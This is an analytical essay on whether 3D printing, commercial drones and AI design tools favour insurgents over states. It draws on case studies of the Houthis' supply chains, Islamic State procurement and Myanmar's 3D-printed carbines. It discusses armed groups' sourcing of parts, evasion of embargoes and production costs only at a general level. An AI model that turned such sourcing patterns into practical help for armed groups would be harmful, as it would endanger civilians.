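# Cheap decentralized manufacturing and the balance between states and insurgents

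## What would it mean for cheap weapons-making to favour insurgents?

Cheap decentralized weapons manufacturing means small groups making or adapting arms in homes and workshops, with tools anyone can buy. Until recently, most rebels bought, stole or smuggled factory-made weapons, or got them from a foreign sponsor. 3D printers, commercial drones and artificial intelligence (AI) models that help with design now let some groups do part of the manufacturing themselves. Writers on war disagree about how much this shifts power away from governments.

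An armed group is any organised armed force that is not part of a state, including drug cartels, village militias and rebel armies. Insurgents are armed groups that fight a government for power or territory. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups* (2025), counted 383 armed groups of humanitarian concern in more than 60 countries. Of those 204 million, 74 million live under a group's full control, and the total has grown by 30 million since 2021. There were about 130 armed conflicts in 2024, more than double the number 15 years earlier, according to the ICRC's *Humanitarian Outlook 2026*. These counts do not show what caused the rise, and insurgents began to fly drones only partway through it.

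### The offense-defense balance in a civil war

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea of an offence-defence balance its best-known form in 1978. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and defence has the advantage when the reverse is true. Jervis divided the idea into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack.

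The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one attack divided by what the attack cost. Bateman and Feldstein (2026), in *Are All Wars Now Drone Wars?*, discuss defenders who fire missiles worth $500,000 to $1 million at long-range drones worth $20,000 to $30,000. The ratio is then between about 17 and 50, which no defender can keep up for long against an equally rich opponent.

Early judgments about new weapons have often been wrong. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts concluded that $20,000 missiles had made half-million-dollar tanks a bad purchase and returned the advantage to the defender. Closer study cast doubt on that conclusion, and Jervis declined to give a firm judgment. Europe's leaders had made a more serious mistake before 1914, when they expected a short war that would favour the attacker. The war was long, and trenches favoured the defender.

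Jervis was writing about states that face each other across a border. Civil wars differ in several ways, including what counts as winning. T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer at the National Defense University in Washington, argued in a paper for the Hoover Institution that insurgents can defeat a foreign army without seizing territory if they keep fighting visibly until policymakers in the foreign capital give up. Survival achieves less against their own government, which has nowhere to withdraw to, and Hammes accepts that insurgents must still win that internal war after the foreigners leave.

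A government also has more to guard than insurgents do. It must protect thousands of military posts, police stations and offices, along with the roads between them, while its attackers need to find only one weak spot. It can pull its people back into fewer, stronger bases, but Hammes points out that it then loses contact with the population, and without that contact it can hardly govern, let alone defeat a rebellion.

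The two sides also have unequal budgets. Jervis's dollar-for-dollar comparison suits rivals of similar wealth. Suppose a government has a hundred times the insurgents' budget and the cost-exchange ratio is 17. If the insurgents spend their whole budget on attacks, the government can stop them all for 17 percent of its own, provided its defences are in the right places. It has many places to defend, so the real share may be higher.

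Governments also attack, through raids and bombing, and insurgents have camps, leaders and friendly villages to defend. A technology that makes attacks cheaper therefore helps whichever side attacks with it, and governments can buy it too. Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites Gaza as an example. He estimates that Israel could generate targets at about ten times its earlier rate, partly through AI systems, and notes that it had drones to strike them while its opponent had nothing comparable.

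Cheap weapons-making favours insurgents if it lets them survive longer, hold more ground or do more damage to the state than they otherwise could. This has to be true after the government has had time to use the same technology and adapt to it.

### What an insurgency needs

Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, define insurgency as a "technology of military conflict" in which small, lightly armed bands fight as guerrillas from rural bases. Communists, nationalists, religious movements and drug traffickers have all used it. Fearon and Laitin proposed that insurgency becomes feasible where the central government is poor, badly organised and politically weak, because such a government polices the countryside badly. According to Stanford University's summary of their findings, extreme poverty, political instability, rough terrain, a large population and outside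 money predicted civil war better than grievances such as inequality or discrimination did. A 3D printer might replace some of the outside money, but it changes none of the other four.

To sustain a rebellion, a group needs weapons, ammunition, people, money, an organisation to direct them, and a refuge for rest and training. New technology helps only if it makes the scarcest of these easier to get. A cheap way of making guns greatly helps a movement with thousands of volunteers and a few hundred guns, but does almost nothing for one that has rifles and no cartridges. A group without a refuge may lose its workshop in the first raid.

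The same logic holds for states. Mandle, in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, observed around the start of 2025 that Ukraine could make about four million drones a year but was still critically short of soldiers. In Sudan's civil war, the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting the army, solved its shortage of air power by getting drones from a sponsor that no garage could have made. According to Feldstein, the United Arab Emirates supplied these Chinese military-grade drones, which helped the group capture the city of El Fasher.

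### Printers, drones and AI models

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, makes an object layer by layer from a digital file. People can email the file across borders, and the same machine can make bicycle parts and gun parts. Tirone and Gilley forecast in 2015 that future printers would remove the cost and skill barriers that had kept armed groups from getting advanced weapons, even weapons of mass destruction. They also expected printing to weaken arms control, which mostly tries to stop states from passing weapons on. A few years later, Hammes gathered more modest but more solid evidence. Printers had become much faster and cheaper, and in 2014 researchers at the University of Virginia had printed and assembled a small drone in about 31 hours for some $800. Printers still make only some of the parts that most weapons need, and groups have to buy the rest.

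Commercial drones are small remotely piloted aircraft sold for photography, farming and sport. The FPV (first-person-view) drone, which is flown using live video from its own camera and often used only once, has become the emblem of the war in Ukraine. A soldier in a trench can knock out a $5 million tank with an off-the-shelf drone whose payload costs $500, according to *Foreign Policy*'s *How to Adapt in an Era of Algorithm Warfare* (2026). That comparison overstates the drone's cost advantage because it leaves out the drones that miss or are stopped. Even so, few earlier weapons let a small group hit a moving target precisely from a distance at such a low price.

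AI design tools are programs that answer technical questions, write code or help turn an idea into a digital design. They differ from the AI that steers a drone in flight, although the same group may want both. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a study for Australia's Lowy Institute, lists AI-assisted navigation, 3D printing and open-source design files among the easily obtained technologies that lower barriers for extremists. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) reported that analysts called the jihadi movement fractured 25 years after the September 11 attacks, and that experts described AI and drones as "force multipliers" for such actors. An AI model can add knowledge, so it should matter most to a group that has materials and people but lacks expertise.

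### Does force spread with technology or with organisation?

Hammes expects these technologies, in combination, to shift the military balance from states towards armed groups. In an interview for the Atlantic Council's *Small, smart, many and cheaper* (2024), he says that "small, smart, and many" weapons can overcome "few and exquisite" ones through numbers. But he also reasons, more cautiously, that armed groups adopt a technology late, once it is common in the society around them, and that it then spreads among them quickly. In the 1980s he worked with ten insurgent groups, and all of them refused the cutting-edge equipment that the United States wanted them to use, because their lives depended on it and they preferred things they knew. Insurgents in Iraq after 2003 adapted household electronics, because every neighbourhood had a shop whose owner could repair them. Commercial drones first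 flew in the late 1990s, but insurgents did not use them for surveillance until 2014 or for attack until 2016.

In *Power to the People*, the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin (2020) describes an old trend that modern technology has made worse, as ordinary people gain access to kinds of weapon that only states used to have. Her argument rests on a distinction between closed and open innovation. Nuclear weapons and radar came out of closed systems, in which governments restricted access. In an open system, anyone may buy a technology, copy it and find a new use for it.

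Dynamite is Cronin's clearest case. Alfred Nobel meant it for mining and construction. It was too unstable for armies to use in their guns, but it suited anarchists and revolutionaries, and governments hesitated to restrict something that railways and mines wanted. As many as 125 varieties came onto the market. Hammes (2020) reports in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, a review of Cronin's book, that the vast majority of the 1,291 bombings Cronin counted took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This pattern probably overstates the factories' influence, since they stood near the industrial regions where anarchists and angry workers lived.

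The Soviet Union at first kept the AK-47, or Kalashnikov rifle, from its own allies. The rifle became famous in 1956 through a photograph of a Hungarian insurgent carrying one. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then used it to gain influence, and within a few years factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it. Cronin links this spread to rebels winning civil wars more often. They won 34.9 percent of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55 percent after 1950, according to *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of scholarly reviews with a reply from Cronin.

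Cronin warns that the rifle was only one reason for the change. Another reason for caution is that the break falls in 1950, several years before the Kalashnikov left the Soviet bloc in significant numbers. The European empires also ended in the same decades, and many of them were already losing the will to fight.

Both precedents also depended on factories, since bombers got dynamite from a commercial industry and rebels got Kalashnikovs from state plants through governments and arms dealers. Supply therefore had a chokepoint, a step that few actors control, which makes rules applied there hard to avoid. Hammes credits regulation with reducing dynamite bombings in Europe, while in the United States, which did not regulate dynamite, they continued until the country dealt with their social causes. Home manufacture would be a larger break with the past than either precedent if it removed the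 need for factories altogether. If makers still depend on a few factory-made parts, supply may still have a chokepoint.

Cronin's critics in the roundtable criticised the theory more than the history. Deborah Avant, a political scientist, objected that it treats state power as the natural remedy for violence and neglects what the same technologies allow governments to do. Avant added that the traits that suit a technology to killing, such as low cost and ease of use, also make it useful for everything else. Cronin replied that the book is about how armed groups innovate and that it does record abuses by states. That is a fair defence of the book's scope, but it leaves open who gains more when both sides adopt the same tools, which is what the balance between them depends on.

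Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, concluded in his book *Nonstate Warfare* that an armed group's military ability depends above all on its institutions and on what it believes it stands to lose, as the Council on Foreign Relations reported in *Guerillas, Warlords, and Militias Fight More Like State Armies, Warns Stephen Biddle*. The book draws on 137 interviews with people who fought in or against armed groups in Croatia, Israel, Iraq, Lebanon and Somalia. His main example is Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, which defended southern Lebanon against Israel in 2006 much as a regular army would and inflicted unexpectedly heavy casualties. Hezbollah had an elected council and a clear hierarchy, and it believed that defeat would destroy it.

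According to Maher in *Land Power Library*, Biddle places every fighting force on a scale from "Fabian" to "Napoleonic". At the Fabian end, fighters never defend ground, scatter widely, hide among civilians and carry only light arms. At the Napoleonic end, they mass in uniform, use the heaviest weapons available and fight decisively for territory. Most real forces lie in between, where fighting demands far more training than at either extreme because dispersed specialists have to rely on one another under fire. Biddle argued in a 2018 article that a group needs both mature institutions and existential stakes to fight well there. Downloadable weapon designs don't provide those institutions, which he said can take a century or more to catch up with high stakes.

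There are two reasons not to treat this as a refutation of Hammes and Cronin. Hezbollah also had modern precision-guided anti-tank weapons, so the effects of good arms and good organisation cannot be separated in the 2006 war. And the theory covers how groups choose to fight, not who wins, as the teaching notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonstate Warfare* state.

The disagreement is over whether cheap weapons replace organisation or require more of it. If they replace it, even loosely organised groups should gain as weapons become cheaper and easier to get. If they require more of it, the same drone will produce very different results depending on who uses it, and a regular army that takes drones seriously should catch up. Hammes's own examples support both views. In Iraq, the use of household electronics in weapons spread from one neighbourhood to the next without central direction,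 whereas the Islamic State needed a special unit with detailed records to make its drones effective.

### Four tests

Cronin says armed groups look for weapons that are, among other things, accessible, cheap, simple, effective, and easy to carry and hide. Price and simplicity are also tests of any new way of making weapons. Two further tests are how long wars last and how governments respond.

- Does it lower cost? The fair comparison is between the full price of a weapon that works, including failed attempts and bought parts, and the price of what the group could otherwise get, such as a smuggled rifle.
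- Does it lower the skill required? A tool may make building easier and leave repair, planning and use as hard as before. Biddle's work on training suggests that those are often the harder part.
- Does it scale up? A few dozen weapons can supply an ambush, while a war uses them up by the thousand. Output has to keep rising when a group spends more, without running into a scarce part, a scarce expert or the lack of a safe building.
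- Does it survive the other side's adaptation? Turkish Bayraktar drones shocked the Russian army early in the Ukraine war, until it organised its air defences and largely neutralised them. Small drones face jamming, which drowns out the radio signals they need for control or navigation. Mandle expected such countermeasures to wear the advantage away. A year later Bateman and Feldstein could still cite an estimate that linked 70 percent of casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war to drones, although there both sides had a state's industry to keep them supplied.

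## What can be made locally, and what must still be bought?

A desktop 3D printer costs less than $1,000, and designs for it circulate freely online. How much an armed group with a printer still needs factories, smugglers and sponsors depends on which weapon parts a small workshop can make well, and in what numbers.

### How a printer makes a part

*Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment*, a 2026 primer by Grand-Clément and Reinertsen for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides 3D printing into four steps. First, a designer draws the object in 3D on a computer and saves it as a file. A program called a slicer then cuts the drawing into thin layers and writes instructions for the printer, such as the temperature, the speed and how much material to lay down at each point. The printer builds the object layer by layer. Finally, someone removes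 any temporary supports, heats, machines or polishes the part if needed, and checks it for faults.

Downloading a file spares a group most of the design work, but the other steps still take skill. The slicer's settings directly affect the quality of the part, and a part that looks perfect can have weak bonds between its layers. Cheap desktop printers melt a plastic thread and squeeze it through a nozzle. Machines that fuse metal powder make strong, complex parts and interest the defence industry far more, but they are expensive, and export controls cover some of them.

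Computer-controlled milling, often called CNC (computer numerical control) machining, also starts from a design file, but the machine cuts material away from a solid block until only the part remains. Milling wastes material and, unlike printing, cannot make closed hollow parts. However, a milled part keeps the known strength of the metal it came from. Some manufacturers print a rough shape, then mill the surfaces that have to fit exactly.

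### What armies print

Armies have money and engineers, so what they print is a fair guide to what printing can do. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen reviewed the public record, interviewed 13 experts and found that armed forces mostly print parts, such as connectors for tanks, fuel nozzles for aircraft and a propeller for a minehunting ship. Most printed missile work appears to involve single components, although the US company Raytheon is often said to have printed 80 percent of a guided missile. Small drones are the main exception, since manufacturers can print nearly the whole airframe and sometimes more. The public record covers what printers can produce much more fully than what armies actually use.

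Printing is most useful to armed forces for repair. A ship's crew or a unit in the field can print a replacement for a part whose original maker has closed, and some interviewees described waits falling from months to days. Printing also makes tools and prototypes quickly, and it can produce light, intricate shapes that other methods cannot.

Armies face four obstacles to printing their own spare parts. Manufacturers are reluctant to share design files, and contracts may forbid armies to make their own spares. Quality varies with the machine, material and settings, especially in metal, so inspectors struggle to certify parts. Advanced printing needs experienced designers and machinists, who are scarce. Printing is also hard to scale up because it is slower than casting and uses more skilled labour.

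An armed group can ignore contracts and certificates, but it still faces the hidden defects that certification is meant to catch. A part that sometimes fails is acceptable in a drone built for a single flight, but not in a rifle that a fighter carries for months. Armies make a similar judgment. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen report that the US Department of Defense has relaxed its requirements for printed drone components, and that the war in Ukraine has made people readier to accept printing despite its drawbacks.

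### Twenty printers and one moulding line

The Covid-19 pandemic left unusually good public data on what ordinary printers can produce, because volunteers in many countries printed protective equipment for hospitals. In *A quantitative analysis of 3D printed face shields and masks during COVID-19*, Novak, Loy and colleagues (2020) used slicing software, with settings for a typical desktop printer, to estimate the print time and plastic needed for 37 face-shield designs. The median design would take 2 hours and 15 minutes to print and use 31 grams of plastic. At their assumed price of $30 a kilogram, the plastic for one shield would cost about 93 cents.

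Suppose a room holds 20 such printers, and each runs for 20 hours a day without a failed print. Each printer makes almost nine frames a day, and the room makes about 178. An injection-moulding machine, which forces molten plastic into a metal mould, would make 2,400 frames in the same 20 hours if it turned out one every 30 seconds. A workshop would need about 270 printers to match it. Only the printing time comes from the study, and the other figures are illustrative. The room's output is realistic, though. *Curved-crease origami face shields for infection control*, an engineering paper on an alternative design, cites printing operations that reached 1,000 shields a week, or roughly 150 a day.

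The moulding line cannot start until it has a mould. If a toolmaker takes six weeks to cut one, the printers will have made nearly 7,500 frames before the line makes its first, and the line will pass their total on its fourth day of work. If the mould costs $10,000, each moulded frame then costs 30 cents, and each printed frame costs $2.30 including labour and wear, printing is cheaper for runs of fewer than 5,000 frames and more expensive for larger ones.

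Published estimates of this break-even point vary widely. According to *Survey on Additive Manufacturing, Cloud 3D Printing and Services* (2017), the engineers Hopkinson and Dickens estimated that laser printing from powder breaks even with moulding at about 600 units for one plastic part and 14,000 for another. Later researchers assumed more idle time for printers and higher labour and overhead costs, which raise the cost of each printed part and lower the break-even point. These estimates are old and printers have since improved, but printing is still the better choice for hundreds of parts and moulding for tens of thousands.

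Better designs and settings can narrow the gap. Novak and colleagues mention a shield that took 54 minutes to print at their standard settings but reportedly less than 20 with a wider nozzle. If every frame took 20 minutes, the same room would make 1,200 a day, half the output of the moulding line. Many small workshops can also produce large numbers together. One American face-shield project counted more than three million printed shields by the middle of 2020. But its volunteers could publish their designs and ask for help openly, and a shield does not have to withstand an explosion or a hard landing.

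The frame was also only part of the product. Someone still had to find clear plastic for the visor, assemble the pieces and disinfect the result, and Novak and colleagues did not count that time in their comparison. With enough printers, production is limited by whichever purchased part runs out first.

Even when printing is slower than moulding, it makes parts easier to redesign, because a change requires editing a file rather than cutting a new mould. A group that needs 50 copies each of six different brackets, and expects to redesign them next month, has little use for a moulding line. In drone warfare, each side keeps altering its equipment to defeat the other's, so this flexibility may matter more than production volume.

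### Made, converted and bought

Few locally made weapons are made without outside supplies. UNIDIR's *Do not try this at home!* (2025) separates weapons made from scratch from those converted from civilian or disabled items. Conversion can be the larger problem, although printed guns get more attention. In the Netherlands, converted firearms make up about 40 percent of the guns seized each year. Most weapons have roughly the same split between local work and outside supply.

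| Part of the weapon | What local workshops do | What usually comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Drone airframes, casings and mounts | Print, mould or cut them | Plastic, fibreglass and metal |
| Small arms | Convert existing guns and make simple ones | Ammunition and, for many designs, factory-made parts |
| Motors and engines | Fit and repair them | The motors and engines themselves |
| Electronics and batteries | Connect and program them | Chips, sensors, radios and battery cells |
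| Propellant and explosives | Produce some types | Industrial chemicals, detonators and military-grade explosives |
| Ammunition | Make mines and simple bombs | Most rifle cartridges |

Workshops are good at making bulky parts that tolerate small errors. An airframe takes up a lot of room in a smuggler's boat, and a slight flaw in its shape may not matter. Chips, battery cells and cartridges are small and easy to carry, but making them reliably takes specialised plants and tight quality control. It therefore makes sense to build the large, simple pieces and import the small, difficult ones. An embargo adds to the incentive to build locally. Prentis reported in *Yemen's Houthis developing increasingly lethal drones with support of Iran* that researchers had found the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls north-western Yemen, had begun making parts at home to get around efforts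 to stop smuggling.

UNIDIR regards knowledge, more than any machine, as the main thing that makes improvised production possible. A group with a good printer may still need someone who has built the weapon before. Some of this knowledge comes from the internet, but much comes from other fighters. The Houthis passed drone expertise to Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, despite their opposing ideologies, and Islamic State members in the Middle East helped the movement's West African branch.

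The United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) asked governments how armed groups in their countries got or tried to get drones. Of the 21 states covered by UNOCT's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), 14 reported commercial purchase, 11 smuggling, 10 local manufacture or modification, and 8 supply by a sponsoring state. Nine of the ten that reported local manufacture or modification also reported another route, most often buying components. The sample was small and voluntary, nobody checked the answers, and the counts include failed attempts. Governments replied by early 2023, when UNOCT saw little evidence that 3D printing was widespread, but later cases suggest that it has grown.

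One government described drones built without aviation parts, mostly from wood, with an engine from a garden machine. The builders still need a factory-made engine, but garden machines are sold so widely that officials cannot easily trace or restrict the sales.

### Where the parts come from

Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, sends investigators to examine captured weapons and trace their parts back to the seller. Its study of missile and drone components bound for Yemen, *Powering the Houthis*, is one of the most detailed public records of what a locally assembled arsenal contains. In June 2025, Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis stopped a boat carrying about 750 tonnes of weapons and material. Investigators documented more than 800 missile and drone components from it, The Jerusalem Post reported. The components carried the brands of companies based in at least 16 countries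 and territories, including China, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United States. The investigators could link only 5 percent of the components to Iranian production.

A brand does not prove where a part was made, since some components in weapons the organisation had traced earlier turned out to be counterfeit. The list still shows that Iran, which supplied the missiles, depends on foreign electronics. Many of those parts have ordinary civilian uses and pass through several sellers before they reach a weapon. Some were less than two years old.

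The boat's cargo suggests that the Houthis' arms industry was not self-sufficient. Labels matched the components to at least a dozen weapon systems, ten of them missiles, and gave the missiles' Iranian names rather than the Houthis' own. Rob Hunter-Perkins, the organisation's head of research, called the cargo "DIY kits" in an interview for *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (AlTaher, 2026). The kits are harder to detect than finished missiles, and assembling them takes technical knowledge that the Houthis evidently have.

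*From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, a 2026 study by the Century Foundation, an American think tank, compiles a database of more than 370 items from almost 140 seizures on the way to the Houthis. About 35 percent of the recorded seizures in 2020 were of components and raw materials, while more than 80 percent of the items seized in 2024 and 2025 were for use in manufacturing. The share of items from China rose from 5 percent in 2015–2018 to 35 percent in 2021–2025, while the share from Iran fell from 37.5 percent to 21 percent, although the earlier sample held only 40 items.

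The two studies seem to disagree about Iran because they counted different things. In the Century Foundation's database, an Iranian missile is one Iranian item, whereas Conflict Armament Research recorded who made each component inside the missile.

Seizures also give a distorted sample, because they include only what patrols and customs officers find. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, yet patrols have captured only five motors for them, all in one shipment, so the most important Iranian parts are probably under-counted. In 2025 shipping companies diverted cargo from Houthi ports to government-controlled Aden. Customs officers there then found dozens of shipments of industrial goods that they might otherwise have missed, which may make the recent shift towards manufacturing supplies look larger than it is.

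Other evidence does point towards more local production. Around 2020, weapons experts noticed that some Houthi missiles, drones and landmines were more crudely built than earlier Iranian ones and concluded that workers in Yemen had assembled them. Satellite measurements of light at six likely production or storage sites rose from 2020, most steeply between 2023 and 2025, though light shows only that a site is busy, not what people do there. The Aden containers provide stronger evidence because they held computer-controlled lathes, robotic welders and machines for making circuit boards, so the Houthis were buying production equipment as well as parts.

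Local production has not shrunk the supply line of Yemen's insurgents. In 2021 Yemeni forces seized 1.5 million landmine detonators in a single shipment. An engineer at a mine-clearance organisation estimated that the charges for that many mines would require about 4,000 tons of imported chemicals, enough to fill 150 large shipping containers. When weapons are made locally, ships carry industrial cargo in place of finished weapons, and that cargo is easier to hide among legitimate trade.

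### Sponsors, shops and captured stocks

The evidence suggests that the Houthis' most powerful weapons owe more to Iranian sponsorship than to cheap decentralized manufacturing. When the Houthis took the capital in 2014, their best weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles. They seized the army's ballistic missiles and had probably used them up by the middle of 2017. From about 2018 they moved to Iranian-designed systems, and they have since hit targets about 2,000 kilometres away. An arms expert who examined their missiles and aerial drones for the Century Foundation found an Iranian equivalent for every major type. The Houthis make missile bodies, fuel and explosives themselves, but still rely on Iran for designs, guidance systems and critical parts. Advisers from Iran and its ally Hezbollah have trained them.

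Local assembly has made it harder to take away the long reach that Iran gave the Houthis. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Seized At Sea* (2024) counts at least 20 Iranian smuggling vessels that the United States and its partners had stopped since 2015. Despite these interceptions, a United Nations embargo, sanctions and years of bombing by Saudi Arabia, Israel and the United States, the Century Foundation found only temporary dips in what the Houthis could do. It attributes much of this resilience to the group's workshops and its many supply routes.

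The Islamic State shows how much an armed group can achieve with money and markets but no sponsor. Between 2015 and 2019 it ran a weapons programme in Iraq and Syria on goods from ordinary suppliers. DW's *Study shows how IS built arsenal in Middle East* (2020) describes a British company that ordered motion-control software from the United States while a luxury car-hire firm in Turkey paid the bill. The key buyers were linked family businesses and individuals near important borders, according to The National's *Turkey played a vital role in ISIS weapons supply chain*. The goods had many possible sellers, but a fairly small circle of people bought them and moved them across the border. The Islamic State also held cities and collected taxes, which gave it workshops and a budget that few armed groups have. Even so, it produced nothing to match the Houthis' ballistic missiles.

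Jihadists in the central Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara that includes Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, have a simpler way to get guns, which is to capture them from government forces. Conflict Armament Research examined weapons recovered from these groups between 2015 and 2023 and found that at least a fifth had come from the stocks of eight North and West African governments. A significant share of their rifle ammunition had most likely come from the region's armies. The Guardian Nigeria's *Sahel jihadists use captured weapons, drones to expand terror campaigns* adds that the groups often take weapons in raids and that researchers found no evidence of direct supply from outside the region. Fighters who can capture better rifles, along with ammunition, would gain little from printing their own.

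Groups with little industry around them can assemble drones, mines and in one case missiles, but the chips, motors and chemicals still come from factories they do not control. In Myanmar, the armed groups that formed after the 2021 coup have no sponsor comparable to Iran. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones there partly to widely available commercial components, open-source knowledge and networks for sharing it. When China restricted exports of drones and related goods to Myanmar, the groups paid more, bought parts instead of complete drones and looked for sellers in other countries, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*.

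## Did 3D-printed guns matter in Myanmar's war?

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021 and killed many of the people who protested. Villagers and students formed militias, and a shadow government, the National Unity Government, began to gather them into the People's Defence Forces. By June these lightly armed bands had inflicted significant casualties on the security forces, according to Crisis Group's *Taking Aim at the Tatmadaw* (2021). (The Tatmadaw is the army.)

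The newer resistance groups were short of almost every kind of weapon. Myanmar's older ethnic armies had fought the government for decades, and many ran their own arms factories. The newer groups had little money and few connections, so they relied on the older armies' generosity and on makeshift guns, according to ACLED, which records political violence worldwide. In 2022, resistance groups told VOA for *Anti-Junta Forces in Myanmar Rely on Homemade Weapons* that they could give factory-made weapons to only 10 percent of their troops. An automatic weapon cost at least $3,000 on the black market. One group in the central region of Sagaing had nearly 1,000 fighters and received about $5,000 a month in donations. Buying each of them an automatic weapon would have taken about 50 years of donations.

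Some groups printed guns instead. They usually made a carbine, a short rifle that fires 9mm pistol cartridges one shot at a time from a magazine. Most of its parts are plastic, and the rest are metal. The Diplomat's *The Impact of Technological Weapons in the Myanmar Conflict* (2025) puts the price of a printer at about $300. Primitivi (2024), in *Anti-Junta Rebels Resort to 3D-Printed Weapons in Myanmar*, estimates that each gun then costs less than $500 and takes roughly two weeks to make. At that rate, the Sagaing group would have needed a little over eight years to arm everyone, a great improvement but still far too slow for a war.

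### How many guns were there?

The Diplomat counts at least 21 reported incidents involving printed guns between 2021 and July 2024, or about one every two months. It does not define an incident, so the total may include seizures and sightings as well as firefights. The army seized 60 printed carbines in September 2023 and 30 more in May 2024, and The Diplomat reports that both caches probably belonged to the People's Defence Forces. Indian authorities found guns of the same type at least twice in the neighbouring state of Manipur, where rival militias were fighting, and alleged that smugglers had brought them from Myanmar.

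These numbers are tiny beside the forces involved. Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar military strength likely half of current estimates* cites a 2023 estimate by the scholar Ye Myo Hein that the military had about 150,000 personnel, roughly 70,000 of them combat soldiers. The People's Defence Forces had an estimated 100,000 members in early 2024, so the 90 seized carbines would have armed fewer than one in a thousand of them. The army surely missed most of the printed guns, but even if it found only one in 20, the total would be 1,800, or fewer than two for every hundred fighters.

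Conventional weapons moved in larger shipments. Security forces seized 200 assault rifles, 20 machine guns and 32,640 rounds of ammunition from a single fuel tanker in the Mandalay region, according to Mizzima's *Large number of firearms and ammunition seized in Mandalay region*. The tanker held more than twice as many guns as the two printed caches combined, and nearly 150 rounds for each gun.

The evidence of their use in combat is even weaker. Primitivi relies largely on photographs and videos that a few people posted on social media. These show that some fighters carried printed guns and fired them in battle, but not how often. The record may miss a lot because fighters had good reason to hide their workshops. It may also exaggerate the role of printed guns, because their novelty attracts more coverage than old rifles get. Neither bias is likely to be large enough to make printed guns,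 which numbered a few thousand at most, a main source of supply.

### Training, checkpoints and raids

Resistance groups gave printed guns to recruits in training, which kept scarce factory-made rifles at the front. Guards carried printed guns at checkpoints, and small parties took them on ambushes of military bases and police stations, hoping to capture better weapons. A gun fires little or only briefly in these jobs, so one that would wear out or jam in a long battle can still be useful.

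Primitivi sees the raids as the start of a cycle in which a group with no weapons prints some, uses them to capture modern rifles, and uses those to capture heavier arms. The logic is sound and some raids followed this pattern, but nobody has published a count of the rifles captured this way. Primitivi notes that fighters used printed guns in only a few combat operations and still preferred factory-made ones for combat.

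Ambushes did not depend on printed guns either. In Chin State, one of the poorest parts of the country, fighters with slingshots and flintlock rifles like those their ancestors had used against the British reported killing some 100 soldiers in the first weeks of their revolt. The army then took their stronghold, the town of Mindat, with about 1,000 troops. Fighters with simple weapons could hurt the army on a road but could not keep it out of a town, and a few printed carbines would hardly have changed that.

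Many groups therefore focused on other weapons. A spokesperson for the Karenni Generation Z, a unit in eastern Myanmar, told VOA that its first home-made hunting rifles were no match for automatic weapons, artillery, jets and helicopters, so it began making mortars for $50 to $80 each. Bands of around 50 people, too small to fight soldiers directly, relied mainly on mines. The National Unity Government reported that it had spent $44 million on military affairs by May 2022, about 22 percent of it on making weapons. That share would have paid for more than 19,000 printed carbines at $500 each. Shortages of printers and skilled makers may partly explain why far fewer appeared, but commanders also had better uses for the money.

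Business Insider's *A young engineer 3D prints drones for rebel forces fighting Myanmar's military* (2023) retells a *Wired* profile of an engineer known only as "3D", who printed semi-automatic rifles for a rebel group before he turned to drones in December 2022. The rifles had not worked well, according to Talk With Rattan's *Drones changed this civil war and linked rebels to the world* (2024), a copy of a *New York Times* report. Drones shaped the war far more than printed guns did, and The Diplomat describes the guns' role as secondary.

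### What printing added to an old craft

Rebels made weapons in workshops long before they had 3D printers. UNIDIR's *Unregulated Production* (2024) describes the craft production of small arms as global and long-standing. During the Second World War, the Polish resistance secretly built several hundred submachine guns. The Small Arms Survey, a research organisation in Geneva, reports that the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) made mortar grenades as large as 120 mm and that the Irish Republican Army produced many types of mortar. Groups in Myanmar were also making mortars and guns. ARES's *Small Arms Survey report*, which summarises a 2018 study by two of the consultancy's researchers, describes craft-made guns as common, hard to count and very uneven in quality.

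Myanmar's war offers a direct comparison, because resistance groups made guns in at least three ways at once. Village workshops made rifles by hand. The Jordan Times' *With homemade rifles, Myanmar self-defence groups take fight to junta* describes some from June 2021 that fired only six of eight rounds properly. Many groups could make only single-shot guns, which must be reloaded after every shot, but one militia in Sagaing told VOA that it had built 100 of them and shared them with other groups. The group with $5,000 a month said it made 30 rifles a month when it could get the materials, so the two caches of printed carbines equalled three months of its output.

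Army defectors had more skill. Radio Free Asia's *Defector group says 4 combat weapons in production for fight against* (2022) reports that a team of former officers and soldiers made automatic submachine guns for about $700 each, compared with $2,700 from a dealer. Their leader said that researching a new gun could cost up to $540,000 and that the team could produce only an eighth as much as a normal manufacturer. If each gun saved $2,000, the team would have to make 270 of them to recover the full $540,000.

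Printing spared its users most of that research. They started with a design that hobbyists had already tested, and enthusiasts abroad helped them fix faults. A student who was good with computers but had never worked metal could make a gun that fired repeatedly, which few village workshops could manage. The new groups gained this ability when they had the fewest resources. Defectors from the 1988 uprising had failed to make guns because they lacked technology and raw materials, according to Min Zaw Oo, who heads a Myanmar research institute.

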